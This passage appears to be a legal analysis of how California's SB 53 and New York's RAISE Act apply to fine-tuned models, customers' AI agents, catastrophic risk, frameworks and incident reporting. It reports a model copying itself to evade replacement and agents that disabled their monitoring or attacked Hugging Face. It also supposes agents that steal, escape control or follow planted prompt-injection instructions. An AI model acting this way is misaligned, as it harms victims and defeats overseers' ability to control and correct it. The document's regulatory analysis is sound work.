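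It isn't clear whether any open-weight base model has passed 10^26 operations. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, by the usual formula. That is roughly six times the estimate for Kimi K2.5 but well below the threshold. A builder that trained Llama 3.1 further, using another 7 × 10^25 operations, would be in the coding company's position.

A company can also end up in the returns firm's position without open weights. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer uses them to adjust a private copy of the model on its own servers. The customer arguably "initiated the training", but on the own-compute reading it would be a frontier developer only if it had itself used more than 10^26 operations.

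### Distillation

A builder can also use distillation to transfer abilities from a large model to a small one without changing the large model's weights. The builder sends the large model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains the small model to produce similar ones. The returns firm might do this to get a cheaper model that handles complaints almost as well as the large one.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The Act's duties would still have applied only to firms that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause would mainly have covered more of the big developers' models. The March 2026 rewrite dropped the clause, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

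Under the present definitions, the large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total, even on the cumulative reading, because the builder hasn't modified the large model and so it isn't the "preceding foundation model." One could argue that the computing used to write the answers should count, since the builder bought it to train the small model, but this would rarely matter. Writing a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes another 5 × 10^22. The total is less than 1% of the threshold.

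### How other laws treat fine-tuning

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, addressed fine-tuning directly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, one version covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, meaning one that had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. This rule would not have covered the returns firm's model, which took only 10^24 operations to fine-tune. It would not have covered the coding company's model either. Its 5 × 10^25 operations exceed the minimum, but its base model was too small to be a covered model.

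SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, has no such number. This slightly favours the own-compute reading, because the drafters could have copied an existing clause if they had wanted to cover fine-tuners. They may, however, have meant the general counting rule to replace that clause.

The European Commission uses a relative test. Under its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The returns firm is far below a third. The coding company would be a provider because it used 83% as much computing power as the base model's training. By the estimates above, Cursor would be one too, since it used more than five times as much as went into training Kimi K2.5.

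| Builder | SB 53 and RAISE Act, own-compute reading | SB 53 and RAISE Act, cumulative reading | SB 1047's fine-tuning rule | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns firm: base 3 × 10^26, own training 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coding company: base 6 × 10^25, own training 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5: base about 6 × 10^24, own training about 3.4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

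To apply the European test, a builder must know how much computing was used to train the base model, which it may be unable to find out. In that case, if the AI Act classes the base as a model with systemic risk, the guidelines allow the builder to compare the computing used for its own training with a third of 10^25 operations instead. The returns firm's 10^24 operations would also be below that threshold.

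## Can harm done by a customer's agent be a "catastrophic risk"?

Harm done by a customer's agent can be a catastrophic risk under both laws, but only if it is enormous and happens in one of a few listed ways. Large developers must manage catastrophic risks in their frameworks, and harm from such a risk is one of the four events that every frontier developer must report. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states use the same definition.

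A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be that this conduct will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

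- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

The text of SB 53 requires both the amount of harm and one of the three kinds of behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them all as alternatives, so under its version an unsupervised agent that stole $50 would count as a catastrophic risk.

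### The developer's conduct in a customer's hands

A developer deploys its model, in the statutory sense, when it sells access to an agent builder. The definition of deployment expressly includes "modification" and "combination with other software", and a scaffold is other software. The developer might argue that what a furniture shop does with the agent is not the developer's conduct, but harm the agent does there can still result from the developer's deployment, even if the developer has never heard of the shop.

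The same applies if the returns firm downloads a frontier model's open weights and fine-tunes them, because the original developer deployed the model by releasing it for modification. The word "storage" extends the definition to theft, such as when a criminal copies the weights from a badly protected server and runs agents on them.

Giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment. Suppose a testing firm receives an unreleased model, and its test agent escapes and attacks a power company. The developer could argue that it had not deployed the model, but the risk would probably still come from the model's "development", which includes outside testing.

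The incident must involve a frontier model, so an agent that runs only on a small distilled model is outside the definition, however much damage it does. Some agents use a large model to plan and a smaller one to carry out the steps. If a frontier model planned a theft and a small model filled in the payment form, the theft arguably still counts as the frontier model's conduct. California's whistleblower rules use the term "foundation model" in their own definition, so a covered employee can also report a danger from agents that run on a frontier developer's smaller models.

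### Is the risk foreseeable and material?

Neither statute defines "foreseeable". Lawyers usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated that kind of harm, though not its details. A developer that sells to agent builders would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an autonomous attack. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that researchers had already tested whether agents could carry out cyberattacks, and that the agents had some success.

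Whether a risk is material depends on whose risk one measures. The shop's returns agent has almost no chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. But the definition is about the developer's deployment of the model, which can include every customer. Suppose 10,000 companies run agents on the model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such a loss. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is

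1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

No single customer would worry about its share of a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar theft, but the developer could hardly call the total risk immaterial. However, neither statute gives a numerical threshold for materiality.

The developer's conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. If a thief, a careless bank and a model each played a substantial part in a loss, the developer's deployment of the model can still have contributed materially. The law firm Goodwin makes the test sound stricter than it is by paraphrasing it as a risk that the model's use "could cause" the harm.

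New York's Act preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. This may help the developer in a lawsuit, but it doesn't change the definition of catastrophic risk. Several parties can contribute to one loss, so the shop's carelessness doesn't prove that the model played no material part. SB 53 has no such clause, but it doesn't prevent a developer from making the same argument.

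### What counts toward 50 people or $1 billion

On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Neither statute defines "serious injury".

A stolen bank balance probably counts as property under SB 53, which covers property that is "tangible or intangible". A bank balance is a claim against the bank, which is ordinarily intangible property, and theft is on the list of behaviours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the July 2025 version of the bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The final text no longer mentions money, so a developer might argue that a stolen balance doesn't count, but the committee's September analysis still used the older phrase to explain the new text.

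Both laws exclude "the loss of value of equity". If agents steal $300 million from a bank's customers and the bank's shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. If agents stole $1.2 billion worth of shares from brokerage accounts, that would count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves. It is less clear whether lost business counts. An airline whose booking system is down for a week loses a lot of revenue, but a court might not regard sales that never happened as lost property.

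### What is "no meaningful human oversight"?

*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sums up this condition as "autonomous". The condition fits agents much better than chatbots, because a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent can find an account, request a transfer and complete it before anyone reads its output.

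When a scaffold carries out a model's request, the result should count as the model's conduct. One could object that the model only produces text and the scaffold moves the money, but that fits badly with the statutes' definition of an AI model, which refers to outputs that affect the outside world. It would also mean that the part of the "catastrophic risk" definition about theft never applies, because no model can steal without other software.

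The July version of SB 53 was broader. It covered crimes committed with "limited human intervention", and it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" whether or not a person was in charge. The final text covers either one only when there is no meaningful oversight.

This has an odd result when a criminal supervises the agent. If a hacker chooses each target, reads each result and approves each step, the agent has plenty of human supervision, so the attack seems to fall outside this part of the definition. The attack probably falls inside it if the hacker types in a goal and comes back two days later. The state could reply that oversight means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, and that the findings mention "malicious uses". But that reply is hard to sustain because the legislature removed the words about assisting in a cyberattack.

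Some deployers require a person to approve every step. Suppose an insurer's claims agent proposes 3,000 payments a day, and one clerk must approve them all in an eight-hour shift. The clerk has 9.6 seconds per payment and sees only a name and an amount. If a click counted as meaningful oversight, the word "meaningful" would add nothing. A sensible test is whether the clerk had the information, time and authority to stop the payment. If the agent hid the real recipient behind a false invoice, the clerk didn't meaningfully oversee the theft, because he thought he was approving something else. But a clerk who opens every file and rejects a tenth of them is supervising the agent, even if one theft gets past him.

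The oversight should have to relate to the harmful conduct itself. A manager who reads a monthly summary oversees the agent in general, but she can't stop a transfer that takes four seconds. Neither statute specifies who must oversee the agent, so it could be the deployer, the agent builder or the developer's own staff. An automatic monitor would not count, because it isn't human. The developer often can't see how its customers supervise their agents, so it may not know which agents lack meaningful oversight.

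### Crimes, cyberattacks and mistakes

Most accidents with agents would not qualify under this part of the definition. If a hospital's agent miscalculates doses and 60 patients die, the harm is large enough, and the agent may have been unsupervised. But a human who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. Brookings gives autonomous "harmful actions at scale" as an example of a catastrophic risk, which is too broad, because an agent that wrongly cancels 100,000 insurance policies does harm at scale without committing any of the listed crimes.

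Theft and murder depend on a person's state of mind, and it is unclear how a court should apply that requirement to a model. The court could infer a purpose from the agent's actions, as courts do with people. A transfer to the wrong account looks like a mistake if the agent reports it, but like theft if the agent deletes the record. A court might also consider the reasoning that some models write out before they act, though this doesn't always reliably explain why a model did something.

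Neither statute defines "cyberattack". The comparison with a human criminal applies only to the four named crimes, so a cyberattack need not be a crime. An agent that breaks into a power company's network and cuts off the supply clearly commits a cyberattack. It is less clear whether an agent does so when it finds a password in a file and uses it without permission to finish its task. An agent that deletes its own company's database using access the company gave it probably doesn't, since "attack" suggests a hostile purpose or unauthorised access. In New York, DIGIT could define the term by rule, but in California only the courts or the legislature could settle its meaning.

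A chemistry agent's help with weapons would qualify even if a person directed it at every step, because this part of the definition does not require autonomy. But the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The committee's September analysis supports a narrow reading of this exclusion, because it distinguishes a search engine that points to facts about pathogens from a model that combines such facts into instructions. An agent that also orders the materials and runs the laboratory equipment provides more than information, so the exclusion would not cover that part of its help.

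Another exclusion covers "lawful activity of the federal government". If a military agency lawfully used an AI agent to disable an enemy's network, the resulting damage would not count, even though the agency is a deployer.

### Is the deployer a "user" whose control an agent can evade?

Neither statute defines "user", but the furniture shop uses the model in the ordinary sense. "Deploy" also includes making a model available "for use", which suggests that whoever receives it for that purpose is a user. California's liberal-construction clause supports including the shop, and in New York the ordinary meaning should be enough. One could argue that only the customer with the cracked table is the user, since the customer also uses the agent, but that would be strange because the shop, unlike the customer, can switch the agent off. If the shop weren't a user, an agent that defeated the shop's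 off switch would qualify only if it had also evaded the developer's control.

An agent can only evade control that someone has over it. A customer who demands a double refund doesn't have that control, so the agent isn't evading it when it refuses because of the shop's policy. If the agent misunderstands the policy, "evade" seems too strong a word. In an experiment described in the committee's September analysis, a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer intended for the new version, which is closer to what the word normally means.

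Trickery by a third party is harder to classify. Suppose a thief writes a message that makes a bank's agent ignore the bank's limits and send money abroad. The agent has escaped the bank's control by following the thief's instructions. This could count as evasion, because the definition doesn't require the agent to act on its own initiative. A developer would reply that it was the thief who evaded the bank's control, using the agent to do it.

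This part of the definition doesn't require a crime or a lack of oversight. It could therefore cover the hospital's agent if, instead of just miscalculating, the agent disabled the control doctors used to stop it, and more than 50 patients died or were seriously injured as a result.

### A fault in the scaffold or a bad decision by the model

The definition excludes harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Every agent combines a model with other software, so without the condition about material contribution, the exclusion would cover harm caused by any agent.

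The exclusion adds to the main definition's requirement of a material contribution, because that requirement is about the developer's conduct and the exclusion is about the model. A developer could contribute to harm by selling access to a model even if the model's outputs did not contribute. For example, an agent builder might create a payment tool only because it had a model to connect to it, and a thief might then break into the tool directly.

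Suppose a misplaced decimal point in a returns agent's scaffold makes the tool pay $9,000 when the model correctly requests a refund of $90. After a little over 112,000 refunds, the excess payments pass $1 billion. The exclusion applies because the model's requests were all correct, and the mistake would not be theft anyway.

Now suppose the tool works properly, but the model invents customers and sends refunds to accounts it controls. The model has materially contributed to the loss. The builder may have been foolish to let the model pay refunds without a limit, but the exclusion does not apply merely because the scaffold's permissions also contributed.

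A harder case is a security agent with permission to shut down computers that are attacking its customers. Suppose a fault in the scaffold adds a hospital group's servers to the list of attackers. The model outputs a shutdown request, the scaffold carries it out, and more than 50 patients are seriously harmed. The shutdown resulted from both the scaffold's error and the model's output.

One could test the model's contribution by imagining it replaced with a simple script that shuts down every machine on the list. The script would have done the same harm, so perhaps the model added nothing material. The security company might answer that it bought a model rather than a script because it wanted something that could detect a mistake. The answer probably depends on what the list showed. If it showed only numerical addresses, no model could have detected the mistake, and the exclusion has a good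 chance of applying. If the servers' names included "intensive care" and the model shut them down anyway, it contributed materially. The developer might not be able to tell which of these happened, because the builder or deployer may hold the only complete records of what the scaffold sent to the model.

### One incident or 600?

Suppose 40 firms run payment agents built on the same frontier model. Because of a flaw in the model, the agents, acting without supervision, steal $2 million from each of 600 victims, 15 per firm. The thefts total $1.2 billion. Whether they exceed the threshold depends on what counts as one incident, and neither statute defines "incident."

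| Way of counting | Incidents | Loss per incident | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By victim | 600 | $2 million | No |
| By firm | 40 | $30 million | No |
| By shared cause | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |

The argument for treating the thefts as one incident is that a single flaw in one model caused them all, and the developer could have prevented them all with one correction. California's liberal-construction clause also supports this reading, since a transparency law that didn't cover a $1.2 billion theft would be missing something important.

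The bill's history supports the opposite reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Six hundred similar thefts would easily fit "course of conduct". The legislature then cut the phrase to "a single incident", and the committee's September analysis reports that amendments had narrowed various definitions in response to opposition. That analysis also warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause failures across a whole sector, but the committee had given the same warning in July, when the bill still had the broader wording, so the warning does little to clarify the narrower wording.

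The timing of the thefts and the connection between them should therefore matter. If they happened over eight months at unrelated firms, they are probably separate incidents despite the shared flaw. If an attacker hid an instruction on a web page that all the agents read on the same night, or if the agents coordinated the thefts, it would be natural to call them one incident. If an update from the developer set off all the thefts within an hour, the case would be somewhere in between, though probably closer to one incident.

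Even if the thefts count as one incident, the loss might not stay above the threshold. If the banks recovered $200 million, the remaining loss would be exactly $1 billion, and the definition requires more than that. Neither law specifies whether recovered money still counts as a loss.

It is much more plausible that "arising from a single incident" applies to both the deaths and the $1 billion than to the $1 billion alone. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, sets out the definition in the second way, and courts do often attach a phrase to the nearest item before it. On that reading, 51 deaths in unrelated events could be enough, and the model would not need to have done any of the listed things, because the list is attached to the words "single incident". But the definition, which is meant for catastrophes, would then cover scattered bad medical advice. The committee's September analysis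 also gives both kinds of harm and then says that "such harm must arise from a single incident".

Even if the thefts counted as 600 separate incidents, the developer would still have to consider what the same flaw could do next, because a catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm. A flaw that made agents steal at 40 firms over eight months might make them steal at all 40 on one night, and that could be a foreseeable and material risk of a single loss above $1 billion.

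## What must the model's developer do about customers' agents before anything goes wrong?

Neither statute requires a model's developer to monitor customers' agents, limit what they can do, or check who runs them. But if a large frontier developer promises any of this in its framework, it has to keep the promise, and the state can sue if it doesn't.

### How a promise about agents becomes binding

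SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require the framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Selling model access to a company that builds agents is deployment, so this review should come before that company gets the model.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold for models that can break into a company's network without human help. For any model above the threshold, the developer promises to scan agents' sessions for signs of an intrusion and to suspend the customer's account within an hour of finding them. If the developer then releases such a model with the scanner switched off, it breaks its framework on the day of release. The Attorney General can act without waiting for an attack or showing that anyone was harmed.

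The statutes call for a review of the model, so the developer need not ask whether the furniture shop has capped its refunds. That is practical for a company with thousands of customers, but a scaffold can greatly change what a model can do. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of completing a 20-step attack if every step must work the first time. If the scaffold lets the model notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time (assuming the attempts are independent), and the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. Neither statute specifies which scaffold the developer must use, and a developer that tested the model only in the scaffold without retries might honestly place it below the threshold.

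The closest requirement to a monitoring duty is that the developer must describe how it handles "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A customer's agent can cause such an incident, so a framework that covered only the developer's own offices would be incomplete. The developer still chooses the method. A company that sells access through an API can scan the text that passes through its servers, but one that publishes its weights can't see what agents do on other people's computers and might only describe how it follows up reports from the public.

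Firm promises are also expensive to keep. If customers run 10 million agent sessions a day and a scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 833 hours, or 104 people working eight-hour days. A developer that promises human review of every alarm must employ those people or violate its framework, while one that promises only "appropriate monitoring" can employ ten. The duty to comply with its own framework therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less than it actually does.

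A developer can also withdraw a promise without permission, but if this materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It could stop scanning sessions on 1 March and announce this on 31 March. Until then, a bank that chose the developer because of the scanning would be relying on an outdated framework.

The bank may never see some of the promises, because developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The exact signs that a scanner looks for are an obvious candidate for redaction. Developers must normally describe what kind of material they have removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The duty to comply presumably covers the redacted passages too, because the redaction rule concerns only the published copy.

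Both statutes define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer also promised in its framework to cap every refund at $500, the Attorney General would struggle to enforce that promise under either law, so the shop would need to have the promise in a contract.

In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks, including after release. SB 53 contains no such general duty, so any such legal responsibility would have to come from other laws or from the developer's own framework.

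### How much detail does New York add?

California's law requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer might write, "We consider autonomous use when we choose our safeguards." That might be enough in California, because it describes an approach. In New York the developer would have to explain which uses it considers, which safeguards it chooses and probably who decides.

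More detail doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because a developer could explain at length that it leaves supervising agents to its customers and never checks how they do it. New York's wording would make this choice easier for an agent builder to see, but wouldn't forbid it.

From 1 January 2027, a developer subject to both laws can publish one framework or two. If it publishes one, California will also be able to enforce the detail that New York requires. If it publishes two, it could keep the Californian one general, but any inconsistency between them would invite the accusation that one was misleading.

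Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, as it implements the law, how detailed a developer's framework must be. Cal OES can't set a minimum by rule, so the Attorney General may have to test how much detail the law requires by suing a developer over a framework that is too vague to comply. In New York, DIGIT can set a standard by rule, and it may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly.

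### OpenAI's frameworks and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI has two relevant documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm in biology, chemistry and other areas. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's designated framework under SB 53 and also summarises its safety practices under the European Union's code of practice. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

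It is uncertain whether California could enforce a promise about agents that appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that it has named a different document as its legal framework. The state could reply that the company's label doesn't matter, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The state's argument fits the definition well. But the statute requires "a" framework, which suggests a single document. Also, if every safety document were binding, companies would have less reason to publish more than the minimum.

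The best-known accusation that a developer broke its framework dates from February 2026, before the newer document existed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for in models rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI gave that rating. The safeguards were meant to protect against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

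OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from its tests that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The group pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

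The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so nobody had to show that the model had harmed anyone. OpenAI broke no promise if its reading is a fair interpretation of its framework. But if the safety report in effect changed the framework, and the change was material, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification, and a note in another document would hardly be enough.

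Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, but if a court always accepted a developer's reading of its own unclear framework, the duty to comply with that framework would have little effect.

The dispute also matters to customers who build agents. A model's autonomy depends partly on its scaffold, since memory and repeated attempts help it work for longer. A developer that adds safeguards only above a certain level of autonomy should therefore test the model in scaffolds at least as good as those its customers are likely to build. Otherwise a customer could take the model past that level without the safeguards in place.

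The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to have been no public action under SB 53 over the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", and be honest about it.

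### What does an agent builder learn from a transparency report?

In a developer's transparency report, an agent builder will probably care most about the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. The software firm behind the returns agent might learn, for example, that the developer doesn't intend the model to make payments without supervision. The report must also include a way to contact the developer, which could help a shop whose agent starts behaving strangely.

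A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A small frontier developer does not have to add these, so a builder that buys a model from a start-up may get only the basic facts.

Even a full report leaves out much of what a builder would want to know. Its summaries concern catastrophic risks, and a model can pass every such assessment and still be bad at reading a returns policy. The report covers only general conditions, so it needn't include those that apply to one customer. Neither statute binds the software firm to the restrictions in the report, so the developer has to put them in its contract if it wants to enforce them.

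A developer can use a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, as its transparency report. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that giving the coding agent internet access can lead to leaked credentials and to prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in text that the agent reads. It advises users to check outputs carefully and to limit the agent to trusted websites. The statutes require nothing this practical from developers, and they don't require users to follow the advice.

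The developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Agents change often, but many of those changes don't trigger this duty.

| Change | Who must publish a new report? |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further and sells the new version | The developer, if the modification is substantial |
| The developer adds a web browser to its agent but leaves the weights alone | Probably nobody |
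| The returns firm fine-tunes a frontier model's open weights and sells the result | Nobody, on the own-compute reading |
| The developer fine-tunes a private copy for one customer on its own servers | Arguably the developer, if the modification is substantial |

Adding the web browser could make the agent far more capable of causing harm, but it involves no training, so the model stays the same. The developer would owe a new report only if the whole agent, including its scaffold, counted as the model.

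When the returns firm fine-tunes open weights, the original developer isn't deploying the new version, and the firm isn't a frontier developer. A shop that buys the new version can read the report on the original model, but can't tell from it whether the fine-tuning weakened the safeguards. With a private copy, the developer deploys the model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand customer emails would rarely change a model substantially, though a large fine-tuning run could.

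Neither statute defines "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and must then follow that test. A small frontier developer has no published test, so a dispute about its model would depend on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### False and misleading statements

The bans on materially false or misleading statements cover what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in sales talk as well as published documents. If a salesperson tells a bank that the developer scans every agent session for intrusions, when it scans one in fifty, the developer has probably broken the law. A false claim that the agent never miscalculates a refund has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so only other laws could apply to it.

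The bans don't force a developer to volunteer information. If the developer scans nothing and never mentions scanning, it has made no false statement. Half-truths are riskier, since "We scan conversations for attacks" could mislead the bank if the scanning covers only the developer's chatbot and the bank's agents use the API.

Both laws exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose scanner had silently failed three weeks earlier might tell the bank in good faith that the scanner was working. Whether that statement was reasonable would depend on what the developer had done to detect such failures.

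The bank itself can't sue under these provisions, and New York's Act expressly creates no private right to do so. The software firm isn't a frontier developer, so the bans don't apply to it even if it repeats the false claim to its own customers. Ordinary law on contracts and deceptive business practices still applies to both companies.

California has already challenged a developer's safety statements, but under older law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models securely and watched them constantly, and that it broke its own internal policies. These accusations closely resemble the duties in SB 53, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public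 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims as unfair competition and public nuisance.

Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to connect each statement to a risk of 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss, and it can ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. SB 53 itself provides only for civil penalties, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so the state could in principle use it alongside the older laws. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

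### When the developer runs the agents itself

The two laws apply most fully to a company that runs agents on a frontier model it trained. If the model's developer sold the returns agent directly to the furniture shop, the developer would also be the agent builder, and the shop would still have no duties under either law. The developer's framework would apply to the model inside the agent, and the bans on misleading statements would cover its claims about catastrophic risk. It would hold the scaffold's records as well as the model's, so it would find it harder to claim it didn't know what the agent was doing.

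Developers also use agents in-house, for example to write code and run experiments. A large frontier developer must review its assessments and mitigations before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". Its framework must also address the risk that such a model gets around oversight. The Associated Press reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

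Neither statute defines "internal use", and it is unclear whether the term includes tests. A developer could argue that it covers only ordinary work, since the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. The state could answer that an agent that escapes during a test is as dangerous as one that escapes during ordinary work, and that California's courts must construe SB 53 liberally.

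In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to settle part of this question by amending SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could get past a third party's security. The request suggests OpenAI doesn't think the present law clearly requires this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, and cites an expert who suspects that stricter rules would hold back OpenAI's competitors.

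A large frontier developer's quarterly summaries to the state must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" may leave a loophole, because a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. But that developer would probably be breaking its own framework, which must cover how it assesses these risks.

Quarterly summaries can arrive after a model's release. If a developer files on 1 April, starts running a new model in-house on 2 April and releases it on 15 June, the state may not receive a summary of the risks from in-house use until 1 July, two weeks after customers began to build agents on the model. If the developer never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, so the confidential summary may be the only account anyone outside the company receives.

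Both states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws. New York's Act lets DIGIT pass the summaries to other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision doesn't mention these summaries.

A bank therefore can't find out from the state that a developer's own agents have learned to switch off their monitors, even if the bank runs agents on the same model. Neither law expressly requires the developer to warn its customers of this. But if the developer kept telling the bank that the model couldn't disable its monitoring, it could hardly claim to be acting in good faith.

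## Which agent failures count as a critical safety incident?

Few failures of a customer's agent are critical safety incidents under either law. An agent that deletes a company's files or refunds the wrong people injures nobody, and the loss is usually nowhere near $1 billion. The California Legislature and the New York State Senate use the same definition, which covers four events:

- Weights: someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
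- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises, and harm results.
- Loss of control: the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

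Deception is the only event that can count as a critical safety incident without causing harm. It is also the event least likely to arise from a customer's agent, because it counts only if the model deceives the company that trained it.

### Stolen or altered weights

A deployer that uses a model through an API normally can't leak the weights, because they stay on the developer's servers. A thief who steals the furniture shop's password and runs 50,000 sessions on its account has used the model without permission, but he hasn't accessed the weights. An attacker who hides an instruction in a customer's email hasn't modified the weights, because he has changed only the model's input.

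The risk is greater for a deployer that holds the weights itself. Suppose a hospital licenses a frontier model and runs it on its own servers. A thief copies the weights through a badly secured agent, then uses the copy in an attack that stops a machine at a clinic and injures one patient. The theft is a critical safety incident because it resulted in bodily injury. If the thief only sells the copy to a competitor, this part of the definition doesn't apply.

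Neither statute specifies whose authorisation counts, but it is presumably that of the owner of the weights. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but its licence may forbid some changes. If a firm breaches the licence by removing the model's safeguards, and the firm's medical agent then gives advice that injures a patient, the injury arguably resulted from an unauthorised modification.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

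Neither statute specifies how much harm must happen before a catastrophic risk has "materialised".

Suppose a bank's agents, acting without supervision, steal $600 million in one night. Even with California's liberal-construction clause, a court would probably require a loss above $1 billion before finding that a risk of such a loss had materialised. The state's Attorney General could argue that the developer's deployment carried a material risk of a loss that large, that the risk materialised when the thefts began, and that the $600 million is harm that resulted. But that argument would also make a $50 theft reportable if the same flaw could have caused a huge one.

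The event may therefore become reportable very late. If a single attack by agents costs each company it hits $4 million, the total doesn't exceed $1 billion until it hits the 251st company. The definition doesn't require reports about the first 250, though they would be more useful.

### Loss of control

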